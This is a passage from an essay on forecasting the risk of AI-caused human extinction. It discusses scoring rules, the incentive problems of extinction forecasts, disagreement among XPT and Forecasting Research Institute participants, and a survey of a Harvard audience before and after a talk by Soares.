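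Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic rule for this reason. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a major hurricane as an example of when such differences matter. A 0.1% chance may not be worth preparing for, a 1% chance could justify serious preparations, and a 10% chance could mean evacuating everyone. A rule that treats 0.1% and 1% as nearly the same suits that decision poorly.

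Some people want to penalize underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates. Karger and colleagues oppose this, arguing that if policymakers ignore anything below 1%, researchers should explain small probabilities to them rather than encourage forecasters to exaggerate.

Even with a better scoring rule, telling forecasters apart can take a lot of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, showing which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts each under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion each under squared error.

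Those numbers are so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would have a true probability below 1%, and the two forecasters disagree only on those, so a contest of only rare events could expose the 1% floor with around 1,000 questions. That is more than twice the 400-odd in the tournaments that Tetlock and his co-authors describe, but it isn't absurd. Such a contest would identify people who are good at forecasting rare events in general. It's much less clear whether they would be good at forecasting extinction, because someone who knows a lot about lightning and falling fridges may know nothing useful about AI.

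Rewards for accuracy cannot encourage honest forecasts of human extinction. Forecasters can collect a payment only if humanity survives, and in that case 0% earns the highest score under both rules. A forecaster who cared only about money would therefore write 0%, whatever they believed.

The XPT paid people to predict one another's answers, which FRI can check immediately. The payments may encourage them to think hard, but they can't reveal a bias that everyone shares. If the percentage format raises everybody's answers tenfold, the best prediction of other people's answers is ten times too high as well. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the medians from the first tournament to become an obvious starting point in any later one, so forecasters might agree more closely without having learned anything about AI.

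*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as benchmark results. The two sides disagree about how much a good record on such questions should count when the same person estimates the probability of human extinction.

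### Disagreement within one format

The format can't explain why people who all answer in percentages disagree so much, whatever it does to the general level of their answers. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold difference within one small group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives 20% for the worried participants and 0.12% for the sceptics, slightly different from the 25% and 0.1% that Karger mentioned in his interview. Those two groups answered the same question after long discussions, and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160.

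Estimates also depend on how fast people expect AI to progress. The Forecasting Research Institute panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. An expert who expects rapid progress should therefore give a higher number in any format.

Dropout may also have affected the expert figures. According to a comment under the tournament's announcement, 51% of the XPT experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas and therefore more willing to believe extinction was likely. This is a guess about personality, but with half the experts gone, the median of those who remained could easily have differed from that of the original group.

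The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 is an extreme case. After hearing Soares argue that advanced AI threatens everyone's life, the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares surveyed had a median of 70%, fourteen times ESPAI's 5%. Some of that gap may come from the format, since they ticked ranges instead of typing a number. But the same people had ticked the same ranges before the event, with a median of 50%, so the format can't have caused the rise. The talk and discussion may have changed people's minds, or they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The rise also looks bigger than it was, because the median moved up by one box and the boxes in that part of the scale are 20 points wide. The mean rose by only 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

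The audience was unusual even before the talk. Of its members, 93% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, while about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70% of American voters in 2023 agreed with the same statement.
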